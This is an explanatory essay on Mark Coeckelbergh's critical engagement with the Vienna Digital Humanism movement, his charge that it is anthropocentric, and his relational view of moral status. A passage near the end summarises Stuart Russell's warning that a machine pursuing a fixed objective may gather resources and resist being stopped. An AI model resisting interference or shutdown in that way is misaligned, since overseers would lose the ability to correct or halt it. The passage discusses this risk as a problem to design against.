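# Mark Coeckelbergh and the Vienna Digital Humanism initiative

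## What is the Vienna Digital Humanism initiative, and what is Coeckelbergh's part in it?

Digital Humanism is a movement of computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists who want human values, human rights and democratic decisions to shape digital technology. It began in 2019 at TU Wien, Vienna's university of technology, and its founding statement, the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, dates from May that year. The group that runs it from TU Wien is called the Digital Humanism Initiative. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, sympathises with the movement but wants it to be more critical, more political and less human-centred.

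Digital humanism is easily confused with the digital humanities, in which scholars use computers to study literature, history and culture. Digital humanists want to change how people design, regulate and use the technology itself. Julian Nida-Rümelin, a Munich philosopher, and Nathalie Weidenfeld introduced the term to German-speaking readers in *Digitaler Humanismus* (2018). The Vienna group adopted the term from their book, as Werthner, Prem and colleagues explain in *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (2022), the movement's first book.

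### The workshop and the manifesto

TU Wien's Faculty of Informatics held the first workshop on 4 and 5 April 2019. The city's department for economic affairs and the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF), which funds research in Vienna, supported it. More than 100 people came from universities, government, industry and civil society. According to the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Summary* of the event, they discussed a proposed manifesto in the closing session and finished the text together online over the following weeks.

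The Digital Humanism Initiative's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019) opens with a remark by Tim Berners-Lee, the founder of the Web: "The system is failing". Its 32 authors then list what they think has gone wrong. A few companies monopolise the Web, social media feed extremism, filter bubbles expose people only to their own side's truths, and privacy gives way to surveillance. The authors also see large benefits, and they don't think the harms are inevitable. They argue that digital technologies result from people's choices, many of them hidden in software, and that these choices carry values and economic interests. Different choices could therefore produce better results. The manifesto's central demand is that "We must shape technologies in accordance with human values and needs", instead of letting technologies shape humans.

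Eleven principles follow, and the first five are political:

- Digital technology should promote democracy and inclusion.
- Privacy and freedom of speech are essential to democracy.
- Lawmakers must set effective rules, after broad public debate, to secure fairness, accountability and transparency in algorithms.
- Regulators need to intervene against tech monopolies, and governments should not leave every decision to markets.
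- Humans must go on making the decisions that could affect human rights. Automated systems may support them but not replace them.

The remaining six are about science and education. They call for computer scientists to work with the social sciences and humanities, stress the special responsibility of universities, and call for researchers to engage with the wider public. Practitioners should accept a share of the responsibility and understand that "no technology is neutral". Engineers need a new curriculum that includes the humanities, and schools should teach informatics and its social effects as early as possible. The version in the 2022 book is blunter on one point, as it also demands changes to social media and online platforms to protect privacy and free expression.

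The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism says little about nature. It acknowledges that digital disruption both "improves and damages our ecology", but none of its eleven principles mentions animals or the environment. Three years later, Werthner and colleagues wrote in the preface to their book that technological progress should serve human freedom and peace "in harmony with nature". By July 2026, Erich Prem, one of the book's editors, had put protection of the environment next to protection of humans on slides that the Digital Humanism Initiative published.

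The founders also disagree among themselves about the manifesto's central demand that "we must shape technologies". Edward A. Lee, a Berkeley engineer and the manifesto's second-listed author, argues in the opening chapter of the 2022 book that people never controlled technology. He sees software engineers as agents of mutation in a Darwinian process. The tools, libraries and programming languages they inherit shape the result more than their deliberate decisions do, and the surrounding culture largely determines which products survive. Lee therefore suggests that privacy laws have achieved little, perhaps because lawmakers assumed it would be enough to change how companies and engineers behave. He thinks laws could also work on users, through education for example, and that "nudging" the process is probably the best anyone can hope for.

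### Humans at the centre

The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism calls for a just and democratic society "with humans at the center of technological progress". How strong a commitment that is depends on the meanings of a few similar-sounding terms.

Humanism is the family of views that start from the dignity, reason and freedom of human beings. Werthner and colleagues trace it to the Renaissance, when scholars and artists centred ethics and aesthetics on humans instead of the divine, and to the Enlightenment, when thinkers added education, human dignity and political freedom. Digital humanists take their strong focus on human rights from this tradition. In the abstract of a keynote for the DIGHUM research conference of November 2025, Nida-Rümelin instead located the core of humanism in human agency, the capacity to act for oneself and take responsibility for one's actions.

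Anthropocentrism is the narrower view that only humans count morally, or that they count far more than any other beings. A humanist need not hold this view, since someone can believe in human dignity and also believe that we owe something to animals for their own sake.

Critical posthumanists criticize humanism's view of humans as separate from animals, nature and machines and ranked above them. Despite the name, they don't want to replace humans. Transhumanists want to improve or extend humans through technology, and so they keep much of the humanist faith in human powers that critical posthumanists question. Prem states in his slides that Digital Humanism is not transhumanism, and lists "Humans are not machines" as one of its principles.

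Human-centred AI ("human-centric" in EU documents) is the view that AI should serve human interests and values and stay under human control. It overlaps heavily with Digital Humanism, and WWTF's *Digital Humanism* page describes the whole movement as a commitment to making technological development human-centred. The manifesto is broader, though, because it also addresses monopolies and school curricula, which are problems with or without AI.

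### What grew out of it

The movement's lecture series began in 2020. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University and another of the manifesto's authors, spoke on 9 June that year about the lessons of Covid-19, and the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Archive and Resources* page lists talks from then until June 2026. Guests have included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen and the economist Daron Acemoğlu. The series has also included political speakers such as Kate Crawford, who spoke on the harm large-scale computing does to the environment and workers, and Cory Doctorow, whose talk was titled "Seize the Means of Computation".

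*Perspectives on Digital Humanism* collects 46 short, free-format pieces by 60 contributors, whom the editors invited from many disciplines. Its eleven parts cover subjects including human control of AI, platform power, digital sovereignty and the pandemic. One chapter, by Anna Bon and colleagues, is about decolonising technology. The editors report the criticism that humanist ideals of education supported beliefs in European cultural supremacy, and they reply that Digital Humanism has no colonial mission and opposes the colonial tendencies of today's technology. A textbook, *Introduction to Digital Humanism*, came out in November 2023, though its official publication year is 2024. In March 2026 the Digital Humanism Initiative celebrated its millionth download.

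Much of the research money comes from WWTF, which issued calls for scientific projects in 2020 and 2023. The 2020 call required computer scientists to work with researchers from the humanities and social sciences. In 2022, the fund and the Vienna Business Agency ran a scheme to bring the movement's principles into the strategies of local companies and research organisations. WWTF's managing director, Michael Stampfer, and his colleague Michael Strassnig are among the manifesto's authors.

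In May 2023 UNESCO awarded TU Wien a chair in Digital Humanism, which the university describes as the first of its kind. The Vienna Doctoral College on Digital Humanism opened in October 2024. TU Wien leads it, with the University of Vienna and WU Wien, the city's business university, as partners. WWTF's *Vienna Doctoral College on Digital Humanism* page lists a grant of €1,799,999 that runs until September 2029.

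Activity picked up again in 2025. The first large public conference took place from 26 to 28 May under the patronage of Austria's president. APA Science's *Erste Digital Humanism Conference in Wien vorgestellt* names the organiser as an association that Prem chairs. A summer school in Kigali, Rwanda, followed in July, and a separate research conference in November. The Digital Humanism Initiative's *News, Events, and Highlights* page includes a September 2025 statement against US attacks on the EU's digital regulation. In 2026 there was a second public conference, at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, and a summer school with sessions on protest movements and on algorithms for citizen assemblies. TU Wien's *Digital Humanism* page records that a Center for Digital Humanism Vienna was founded that year.

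### Coeckelbergh's documented part

Coeckelbergh has been Professor of Philosophy of Media and Technology at the University of Vienna since 2015, according to the university's *Mark Coeckelbergh* page. He also holds a research chair at the Czech Academy of Sciences in Prague and sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI. He was already in Vienna, lecturing on the ethics of AI and robots, when the TU Wien group met in 2019.

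Coeckelbergh had no visible part in the founding. He is not listed on the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Speakers* page for the workshop or among the manifesto's authors, although three of them worked at his university. He may have signed the manifesto later, since anyone can sign, but the Initiative's *Supporters* page shows only the ten most recent of its 1,269 signatures.

The following years look much the same. The lecture archive contains no talk by him, and the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Speakers, Panelists and Moderators* list does not include him. In July 2023 the initiative co-hosted a summit on AI and democracy, a subject he was lecturing on constantly at the time. *Digital Humanism Summit on AI and Democratic Sustainability* (2023), a press release from IWM, the Vienna institute that co-organised the summit, names 18 speakers, and he is not among them. He wrote none of the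 chapters in *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*, though people often connect him with the book. These lists record only public roles, so he may well have been in the audience.

In December 2024, Coeckelbergh sent a philosophy mailing list a circular, *Doctoral College Digital Humanism* (Coeckelbergh, 2024), announcing the new college and its first five PhD posts, on topics such as AI transparency, sustainability and effects on democracy. He wrote, "I'm one of the supervisors," and described himself as a co-supervisor when he advertised posts at the college again on Bluesky. This is his firmest tie to the movement. He supervises doctoral students in a programme that carries the movement's name, but he doesn't direct the programme. The fund's page lists Sophie Lecheler as the University of Vienna's co-principal investigator.

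Coeckelbergh later gave a talk for a general audience, "What is Digital Humanism?", on 22 January 2025 and joined a panel on "AI and eco-social regeneration" on 26 May 2025, according to the list of activities on the University of Vienna's *Univ.-Prof. Mark Coeckelbergh, PhD* page. The entry for the panel gives no venue, but the Digital Humanism Conference opened that day, and another panellist, the cultural manager Christoph Thun-Hohenstein, had been announced as a speaker there (Digital Humanism Conference, 2025). The two men had already shared a stage in November 2024, so their appearing together is weak evidence on its own, but combined with the date it makes a conference session the most likely explanation.

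Coeckelbergh also has a personal link to the initiative through Prem, who co-edited the 2022 book and chairs the conference association. The University of Vienna's website lists Prem as a member of Coeckelbergh's research group, and Prem gave that group as his affiliation in *Principles of digital humanism* (2024), his account of the movement. The paper appeared in the same volume of the *Journal of Responsible Technology* as an article by Coeckelbergh.

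Coeckelbergh sets out his view in that article, *What is digital humanism? A conceptual analysis and an argument* (2024), where he takes up "the role of a critical friend of digital humanism". A law blogger had already quoted this passage in December 2023, in the post *Digital Humanism*, so Coeckelbergh had published his criticism about a year before he advertised the doctoral posts. The talk and the panel came later still.

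## What does Coeckelbergh say digital humanism is, and how does he want to change it?

In a short discussion paper in the *Journal of Responsible Technology*, Coeckelbergh (March 2024) observes that the term "digital humanism" is becoming more popular among academics and asks what it means. He breaks the idea into "at least 6 components", raises objections, and argues for a version that is more critical, more posthumanist and more political. He seems to stand by the paper. His *keynotes & invited talks* page lists a January 2025 talk with the same title in a University of Vienna lecture series, "Foundations and Methods of Digital Humanism", and his *book chapters* page lists a 2026 reprint.

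### Humans as non-machines

The first component is a picture of the human being. Digital humanists object that people increasingly see and treat one another as machines. Coeckelbergh calls the thinking behind this objection a "negative anthropology", meaning that it defines humans by what they are not. Modern humanists insisted that humans are not machines, and their successors insist that humans are not robots or artificial intelligences. He cites his own earlier work for the term, most likely the 2019 chapter "Monster Anthropologies and Technology", since the page number fits.

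Coeckelbergh traces this way of thinking back at least to Descartes. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes explained animals and the human body as machines, then looked for what sets people apart. He proposed two tests that a machine in human shape would fail. It could not put words together to answer whatever anyone said to it. It would also fail at some tasks, however well it did others, because its parts would suit only particular actions. He thought humans pass both tests because they have reason.

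Such a definition depends partly on what machines can do, which changes. ChatGPT can answer almost anything people type into it, so Descartes's first test no longer separates humans from machines. Anyone who relied on that test must now find another difference, which may last only until engineers build the next system. The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism had already weakened this contrast in 2019 by stating that machines surpass humans at many tasks in "speed, precision, and even analytic deduction".

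For Descartes, the contrast with machines also separated humans from everything else on earth, because he thought that animals were machines. Few people now believe that a dog is a machine, so for most people the contrast no longer separates humans from other animals.

Digital humanists can answer this criticism fairly well. Coeckelbergh reports that they hold both that humans are not AI systems and that nobody should treat them as such. The second claim doesn't depend on what machines can do. An employer who schedules a warehouse worker's every second does wrong even if robots learn to write poetry. Nida-Rümelin's account of humanism, which rests on agency and responsibility, is even less open to the criticism because it describes humans by something they have. The criticism applies mainly when people use slogans like Prem's "Humans are not machines" as definitions.

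Descartes is an awkward ancestor for humanism because posthumanists can claim him too. According to *Dissolving Nature*, a paper on Descartes and posthumanism, he modelled living bodies so thoroughly on the technology of his day that he made it harder to think of humans as unique.

Philosophers also use "negative anthropology" to mean the idea that the human has no fixed essence. Bajohr and Edinger (2021), in *Negative Anthropologie*, trace this idea from its roots in Hegel, Feuerbach and Nietzsche through 20th-century thinkers such as Hannah Arendt. In *CP and Negative Anthropology* (2025), a critical posthumanist sees value in keeping the human as "an underdetermined question mark" and complains that other critical posthumanists tend to ignore this option. Machines can't undermine this kind of anthropology, since it doesn't define the human by contrast with them. It might even suit Coeckelbergh,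 who puts the "post" of "(post)humanism" in brackets.

### Control, values, education, community and politics

The second component is control. Digital humanists fear that people have lost control over digital technology through automation, or soon will, and AI is their usual example. Coeckelbergh sees this as the same defence of the human, now as the one who ought to be in charge. The manifesto is more specific than his summary. It reserves for humans the decisions that could affect human rights, and the Digital Humanism Initiative's plain-language version gives policing, welfare, hiring and healthcare as examples. The manifesto's general demand that "we must shape technologies" is closer to what he describes, but Lee, its second-listed author, doubts that people ever had such control.

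Third, digital humanists want technology to match human goals and values. Many also want developers to build in dignity, fairness, accountability and human rights from an early stage, so that lawmakers don't have to repair the damage afterwards. Coeckelbergh points out that this isn't new. Researchers in value-sensitive design already work out which values a product affects and design for them, and those in responsible innovation try to anticipate social effects while the research is still under way. He thinks digital humanists add an explicit moral message that nobody should sacrifice humanistic values to technological progress.

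Coeckelbergh adds most of his own ideas to the fourth component, interdisciplinarity and education. Digital humanists want engineers to learn ethics and to work with humanities scholars. He also wants people in the humanities to learn about digital technology, because they often don't realise how deeply it affects society and even their own thinking. The manifesto's demands on education concern schools and engineers, and don't include computing lessons for philosophers. EU policymakers stress jobs as the reason to teach everyone the basics, but he thinks a humanist should care about people's all-round development as human beings.

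Coeckelbergh's fifth component is community, which he finds more in what digital humanists do than in how they define themselves. Renaissance and Enlightenment humanists formed networks of writers, thinkers and artists, which often led to friendships and political action. These networks depended on the printing press and the novel. Digital humanists use email and social media in the same way, and they still write manifestos. If humanists needed the printing press to become a movement, then technology helped to make humanism, and humanists can't easily treat technology as an outside threat to the human.

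The last component is politics. Digital humanists see the faults as systemic and call for reforms, some of them radical. Christian Fuchs, for example, questions capitalism. They are also committed to democracy. Coeckelbergh adds that technologies are already political, because they develop under particular political conditions and have political consequences. Anyone who tries to change technology is therefore engaged in politics "by definition".

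That last argument is too broad, since it would also make a committee that standardises phone chargers a political movement. Coeckelbergh himself wavers a little, first calling digital humanism a "(potentially) political movement" and later concluding that it is "already political". His demand for a more political version therefore has to rest on particular aims that the movement lacks.

### Can people shape technology without being shaped by it?

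The movement's view of how humans relate to technology is one of the "controversial issues" that Coeckelbergh wants to reopen. He had stated his own view a few years earlier, during the pandemic, in a passage quoted in REBALANCE's *technology is always partly human*. There he calls for a politics based on "a relational view of humans" and describes human life as a "becoming-with-technology". What people want and can do develops along with the tools they use, rather than being fixed beforehand. He wants "processes and structures that enable us to participate in that becoming", with due regard for limits. This is a weaker aim than control, because taking part in a process doesn't mean commanding it.

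The Digital Humanism Initiative's manifesto is inconsistent about how humans and technology relate. It describes "the co-evolution of technology and humankind" and says that digital disruption is "blurring the human and the machine". Both phrases could come from a posthumanist. Three paragraphs later, however, it demands that people shape technologies "instead of allowing technologies to shape humans". If humans and technology co-evolve, each constantly shapes the other, so people can't shape technology without also being shaped by it.

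A sympathetic reader can reconcile the two passages by taking co-evolution as a description and the demand as a goal. Technology will always change people, and people should have a say in how. The authors' wish to influence "the complex interplay of technology and humankind" supports this reading, which would mean they want much the same as Coeckelbergh. But the demand, as worded, treats technology's influence on people as something to prevent, so his objection is fair to that sentence, though not to the manifesto as a whole.

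The objection is stronger against some other digital humanists. Klaus Staudacher, writing for the Bavarian research institute bidt in *Digital Humanism*, says that digital humanism favours "an instrumental approach to digital technologies". In his view digital technologies are ambivalent, and whether they make life more humane depends on how people use and develop them. The manifesto's claim that "no technology is neutral" is closer to Coeckelbergh's position. The education paper *Cyber Humanism in Education* (2025) makes the same complaint about the movement in general, that it tends to preserve "a conceptual separation between humans and technologies". This describes Staudacher's position well but leaves out the manifesto's passage on co-evolution.

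In *Key statements and conclusions from DigHum2025* (2025), the conference organisers reject technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. They call for digital technologies and society's basic institutions to co-evolve. Co-evolution, which in 2019 was something happening to humankind, is now a goal, and institutions have replaced humankind in it. This removes the contradiction, but it also drops the idea that technology changes what people are, which is the part that interests Coeckelbergh.

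### The charge of anthropocentrism

Coeckelbergh's other main criticism is that the movement is anthropocentric. The manifesto's wording offers plenty of support for this, including the phrases "humans at the center of technological progress", "human-centered innovation" and "human values and needs". It mentions "our ecology" only once, in a list with jobs and wealth, as if nature were another possession that people might gain or lose.

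The Vienna Manifesto wants humans at the centre *of technological progress*, and it criticises monopolies, surveillance and hidden software choices that push people aside. Putting people ahead of platforms doesn't require putting them ahead of other animals, so the manifesto isn't claiming that only humans count morally. The objection therefore identifies an omission. An engineer who followed all eleven principles would have no reason to ask what a data centre does to a river, unless people depended on the river. "Human values" can include care for nature, but then nature is protected only as far as people want it to be.

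The movement has since made some room for the objection. Prem's own paper, in the same volume of the journal, is subtitled "A critical post-humanist view". Coeckelbergh spoke at the Digital Humanism Conference in May 2025, according to his *keynotes & invited talks* page, on a panel about "AI and eco-social regeneration", one of the subjects the founders had passed over.

### A more political version

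The manifesto already calls for regulation, action against monopolies and limits on markets, which makes the demand for more politics look weaker at first. But its reason for acting against monopolies is fairly conventional. The aim is to "restore market competitiveness" because monopolies stifle innovation, which is an argument for repairing the market. The list of people encouraged to take part in making policy includes academics, industrial leaders, politicians, policymakers and professional societies, but not trade unions or users' groups, although the manifesto does ask for "broad societal engagement" elsewhere.

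Coeckelbergh's book *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What To Do About It* (February 2024) gives a better idea of what he would add. Ahn (2025) quotes it at some length in a review, *Mark Coeckelbergh Wants “Democratic AI” to Build a Common World*. Coeckelbergh writes in the book that people want to be masters of the new technologies, but "We do not steer but we are steered". At worst they are the rowers, who supply the data from which others get rich. He lists this complaint about lost control as a component of digital humanism, and in the book he makes it himself. Unlike a simple defender of human control, he also names who has taken it, namely the companies that own the technology and the governments that use it to make decisions about people's lives.

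Coeckelbergh sees democracy as more than majority rule. It requires "the participation in, and co-creation, of a common world", in which citizens discuss what is good for all of them. Algorithms that work out each user's preferences and tailor content to them break up this common world, until public opinion is just "a collection of private opinions". They can also weaken what he calls epistemic agency, a person's capacity to form their own beliefs, and the right to vote means little to someone whose political beliefs come from manipulation.

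Ahn reports that Coeckelbergh wants developers to build public values into AI from the start. They could, for example, rework tools like ChatGPT to counter misinformation and reduce polarisation. He also wants stronger democratic oversight of big technology companies, a revived press, and civic education that fosters "digital humanism", a term he uses here with approval. He thinks citizens should decide what the common good is and experts should put it into practice, with permanent institutions where experts and elected representatives talk to each other. Ahn doubts that the two roles can be separated so neatly, and Coeckelbergh concedes that the idea needs more work.

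Coeckelbergh is cautious about economics. He discusses platform cooperatives and public ownership of digital infrastructure, both of which go beyond anything in the manifesto, but he endorses neither. He doesn't want to ban TikTok, though he thinks such platforms isolate their users and so harm democracy. He mainly wants citizens to have a larger part in decisions about technology, and his "more political" digital humanism doesn't call for a break with capitalism.

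The movement's language has become more political. In the call for the Association of Digital Humanism's *Digital Humanism Conference 2026*, the organisers write about war, trade conflicts and AI speculation, and describe digital technologies as infrastructures of power. This view is closer to Coeckelbergh's diagnosis than the manifesto was, but a better diagnosis doesn't by itself give citizens a bigger role.

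It is harder to see how the political half of his proposal fits with the posthumanist half. Describing his book *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What To Do About It*, Coeckelbergh says he hopes to "revamp humanism for the 21st century", and the publisher's contents list includes a chapter titled "AI for democracy and a new Renaissance". The remedies in Ahn's review are all for human citizens. A posthumanist politics would also have to give animals, ecosystems or perhaps machines some place in the common world.

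Coeckelbergh had seen the difficulty long before. In *The Public Thing*, a paper on whether artefacts have politics, Coeckelbergh (2009) used the work of Arendt and the French sociologist Bruno Latour to explore a concept of society that includes non-humans. He warned that adopting this concept would mean giving up the metaphysical foundation for the belief in the absolute value and dignity of humans, and that people should do so only if they gain something in return. The loss would be especially serious for digital humanists, because they base their case against surveillance and automated decisions on human dignity and human rights.

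## Why does he object to putting the human at the centre of AI ethics?

Coeckelbergh's objection grew out of earlier work on animals and robots. Several years before the Vienna Manifesto, he was asking what gives a being moral status, meaning that people owe it something for its own sake. He came to think that the way philosophers usually approach this question favours humans from the start. He set out his alternative, the relational view, in *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), and developed it further with David Gunkel of Northern Illinois University.

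### Why he stopped looking for the right property

Most philosophers who argue about moral status look for a property that confers it. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, sets out their reasoning in three steps, which in plain words are:

- This being has a certain property, such as the capacity to suffer.
- Any being with that property has moral status.
- Therefore this being has moral status.

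Peter Singer bases moral status on the capacity to suffer, and Tom Regan on being the "subject of a life", a creature whose own welfare matters to it. Both conclude that many animals, not only humans, have moral status. Coeckelbergh still objects to their method of deriving moral status from a creature's properties.

He doubts that anyone can be sure of either premise. Suffering and consciousness are inner states, and nobody can observe them directly in another being. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2014), in *Facing Animals*, give the example of a lobster that makes a sound as it cooks, which might express pain or be a reflex. Finding a nervous system wouldn't settle the matter, because someone would still have to decide how complex it must be for the animal to feel pain. Even if scientists agreed on what lobsters feel, they wouldn't have shown that moral status depends on feeling, and Coeckelbergh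 remarks that nobody has a "Book of Values" in which to look that up.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because people can act reasonably without certainty. A cook who thinks a lobster probably feels pain has a good reason to kill it before boiling it. Jeff Sebo argues similarly in *The Moral Circle* (2025) that a high enough probability of sentience is a reason to give an AI system moral status. After the philosopher Steve Torrance commented on his book, Coeckelbergh partly conceded the point, accepting that the demand for certainty came from Descartes, whose way of thinking he wanted to leave behind.

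His argument is stronger when he describes how people behave. They eat pigs, which can feel pain, and treat dogs as members of the family, for reasons that have little to do with biology. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel note that farming families often forbid their children to name young animals that will go to slaughter. English speakers call the meat pork rather than pig. On an industrial farm, the buildings and machinery make it hardly possible for workers to form a personal relation with any one animal. People can also treat machines much as they treat pets. They stroke and talk to Paro, a robot that looks like a baby seal, though they usually know it is a machine. They do this without first establishing that Paro has some property and then working out how to treat it.

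Coeckelbergh concludes that moral status grows out of relations, which for him involve not only affection but also language, habits, technology, religion and places. These all influence how a being appears to people before they reason about it, and he calls them "conditions of possibility" for ascribing moral status. Gunkel, in his 2013 review of *Growing Moral Relations*, quotes the book's central claim that what matters morally is "not what the entity in question is, but how the entity appears".

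Coeckelbergh warns that if "has relations" replaced "can suffer" as the test for moral status, relations would become one more abstraction. He wants ethics to start instead with a person who faces a particular animal or machine and has to decide how to respond. Philosophers can help by examining the words and institutions that partly settle that decision in advance, such as the word "livestock".

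His charge of anthropocentrism follows from this. Singer begins with human suffering and Regan with human lives, and each then asks which animals are similar enough to qualify. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel consider this anthropocentric even when the animals do qualify, because the human remains the standard. *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, 2025) points out that the same procedure has also harmed people, since those in power have used traits such as rationality to rank other groups as less than human.

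The relational view also relies on humans, however. Coeckelbergh accepts that humans are the ones who ascribe moral status, and that how a being appears to them depends on human language and culture. Henrik Skaug Sætra, one of his critics, called the approach "neo-anthropocentric" in the title of a 2021 paper. Coeckelbergh can reply that humans can judge moral status without being the standard for it, as when a person decides that a river has moral status. But if what matters is how the river appears to people, its moral status still depends heavily on the people looking at it.

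### Does moral status then depend on who happens to care?

If moral status comes from relations, a being that nobody cares about would seem to have none. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh name Vincent Müller, Kęstutis Mosakas and Anna Puzio among the critics who fear that the view leads to relativism, with a being's status changing from one setting to the next.

Coeckelbergh replies that moral status, once established, is a social fact. Money is similar, though the comparison isn't his. A banknote has value only because people treat it as valuable, but no one person can make it worthless by deciding that it is. Likewise, someone who feels nothing for dogs can't cancel the moral status dogs have in a society that protects them. A shared language also limits which claims about moral status make sense. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh describe their position as a form of pluralism, in which different cultures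 share norms but interpret them differently.

He has changed his mind about how much people can do to alter moral standing. In 2013 he wrote that it "can neither be declared nor decided" and has to grow. In *Facing Animals*, published a few months later, he and Gunkel wrote that a declaration like India's, that dolphins are "non-human persons", changes the animals' standing. By 2023 he held that such declarations help create moral status. This gives campaigners and lawmakers a bigger role than his earlier view that standing has to grow.

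The reply deals with indifferent individuals but not with indifferent societies. *Facing Animals* itself contains the hardest case, the conservationist Aldo Leopold's account of how Odysseus came home from Troy and hanged a dozen slave girls on one rope. In Odysseus's world, the girls' status as property was a stable social fact, and the language of the time supported it. If moral status were only a social fact, Odysseus would have wronged nobody. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel plainly don't believe this, since they call the hanging an act of violence and blame the earlier decision to class the girls as things.

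Most people would say the decision was wrong because the girls could suffer and had lives of their own, and those are properties. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote a more general version of this objection from Sven Nyholm. Nyholm agrees that people don't usually identify a being's mental properties before deciding how to treat it, but he thinks those properties may still determine which treatment is appropriate.

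Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never wanted to abolish properties, only to reverse the order. In their view, people first respond to others in certain ways and afterwards "find" in them the properties that justify the response. They also suggest that those who start from properties are relationalists without realising it.

This is a plausible psychological account of how people come to their beliefs about moral status, but Nyholm was asking what would make those beliefs right. Coeckelbergh says that some ways of ascribing status are better than others, and that people must work out which by looking at particular cases, but he doesn't say what makes one better. He also acknowledges that *The Moral Standing of Machines* makes no direct claims about which beings have moral status. The relational view is therefore most useful for criticising how people draw moral boundaries, and much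 less useful for deciding where to draw them.

### Climate, policy and two meanings of "human-centred"

Coeckelbergh called the last chapter of *AI Ethics* (2020) "It's the Climate, Stupid!" Santoni de Sio (2021) reports in *Mark Coeckelbergh, AI Ethics, Mit Press, 2021* that the chapter questions whether people should worry so much about AI while climate change, poverty and lack of water remain unsolved. Coeckelbergh thinks that AI can help, provided people see it as a human creation and not as a force that will lift them out of their condition. He fears that it could become an "alienation machine" through which people deny that they are vulnerable, bodily and dependent on the Earth. He had Elon Musk's space plans in mind, and in an interview with the Social Trends Institute he criticised the "space craze" among technology billionaires.

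A reader could agree with all of this and still be fully human-centred. Drought and migration are disasters for people, and the "earthly" condition that Coeckelbergh defends, an idea he takes from Hannah Arendt, is the human one. Concern about the climate doesn't by itself give moral status to anything non-human. The case for that status comes from the relational view, which Gunkel and Coeckelbergh admit nobody has yet applied to climate change. Coeckelbergh (2023) has begun to bring the subjects together in *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, where he argues for connecting environmental ethics with the ethics of technology and adding political philosophy to both.

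Meanwhile, he was a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (April 2019) endorsed human-centric AI, the language he criticises. Belonging to a group of about fifty doesn't prove that he liked the term, though his membership looks inconsistent with his criticism. Under the guidelines, developers should also consider the environment and other living beings, so the group can't have meant that only humans matter.

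"Human-centred" covers two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that humans should oversee AI systems and be able to overrule them. The second is that only human interests count, or that they always come first. A person can accept either claim without the other. A conservation agency might require its staff to approve every decision an AI system makes about a forest, and use that control to protect owls. A company might let unsupervised software make its decisions, but use it to serve only human customers.

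Coeckelbergh rejects the claim about interests. He and Gunkel write that humans "need not be the moral reference point", and they count their approach as a kind of critical posthumanism. In a 2016 reply to the philosopher Michal Piekarski, who had emphasised speech as essentially human, they reject both anthropocentrism and the belief in a human essence. They write, "If we need a humanism, it is not this kind of humanism." This leaves room for another kind of humanism, which is roughly what Coeckelbergh later asked digital humanists to develop.

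He doesn't reject human control, though he is sceptical about how much control people can have. In *AI Ethics* he follows Aristotle in holding that people are responsible only for what they control and only if they know what they are doing. AI makes both conditions harder to meet. The driver of a partly automated car may not have been able to prevent a crash or to foresee how the car would behave. He treats this as a problem, which suggests that he doesn't want to leave decisions to machines.

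### Russell's deferential machines

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, also combines the claims about control and interests in his chapter for *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*. Coeckelbergh doesn't discuss Russell in his main papers on moral standing, so the comparison that follows isn't Coeckelbergh's.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell warns about capable machines that pursue a fixed objective. If the objective is slightly wrong, such a machine may do great harm. It may also gather resources and resist interference, since it cannot achieve its objective if it is stopped. Russell cites the Vienna Manifesto's central demand about human values. He proposes, both here and in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, building machines that remain uncertain about what humans want.

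Uncertainty can make a machine defer to people. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 points of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 points of harm. If it acts at once, the expected result is 2 points. If it first lets a well-informed person veto the action, the harmful outcomes drop out and the expected result rises to 6, so by its own estimate the machine does better to leave the person in charge. This works only while the machine is unsure and the person judges well.

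Coeckelbergh has no reason to object to the veto. But Russell's machine learns only what humans want, so a forest or a herd of cattle affects its decisions only if people care about them. Because the proposal keeps human interests as the measure of success as well as securing human control, for Coeckelbergh it could be only part of an ethics of AI. He would also expect problems with learning what people want, because a machine that studies human wishes will change some of them in the process.

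The two men also worry about different threats. Russell fears that machines will take control. According to Santoni de Sio, Coeckelbergh argued in 2020 that superintelligence was ethically irrelevant for the time being, because general AI wasn't close. AI's progress since then has made that dismissal hard to defend. But a machine that obeys humans perfectly can still ruin a river, so Coeckelbergh's criticism of human-centredness doesn't depend on that dismissal.

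### A data centre in a drought

Suppose a data centre cools its servers with water from a river, and most of this water evaporates. A drought cuts the river's flow to 100 units a day. The nearby town needs 30 units, the data centre uses 20, and the fish downstream will survive only if 60 stay in the river. These demands total 110 units, 10 more than the river supplies, so they can't all be met.

A planner who counts only human interests compares how each choice would affect people. If the data centre used half as much water, its customers would wait longer for their results. If the fish died, anglers would lose their sport, some businesses would lose money, and people who love the river would grieve. The planner might well decide to save the fish. But if nobody fished there or would miss the fish, the planner would have no reason to cut the data centre's water supply.

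Someone who follows Singer would also count the suffering of the fish, if fish can suffer, but not the river itself, because it isn't conscious. So people can give up anthropocentrism without adopting the relational view. Coeckelbergh's complaint that digital humanists overlook animals would still hold even if his own theory of moral status failed.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think that the search for properties works worst for rivers and forests, and that environmental ethics has had to be relational from the beginning. Their approach would start here with how the river came to be seen as a supply of cooling water. The permit may describe it in litres per second, while people downstream call it by name and have fished in it for generations. The engineers who set the pumps may never have seen it. A planner who took the relational view would consider these other relations in the decision and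 hold the operator responsible for the death of the fish, even if no human was worse off. The data centre could then postpone non-urgent work until it rained.

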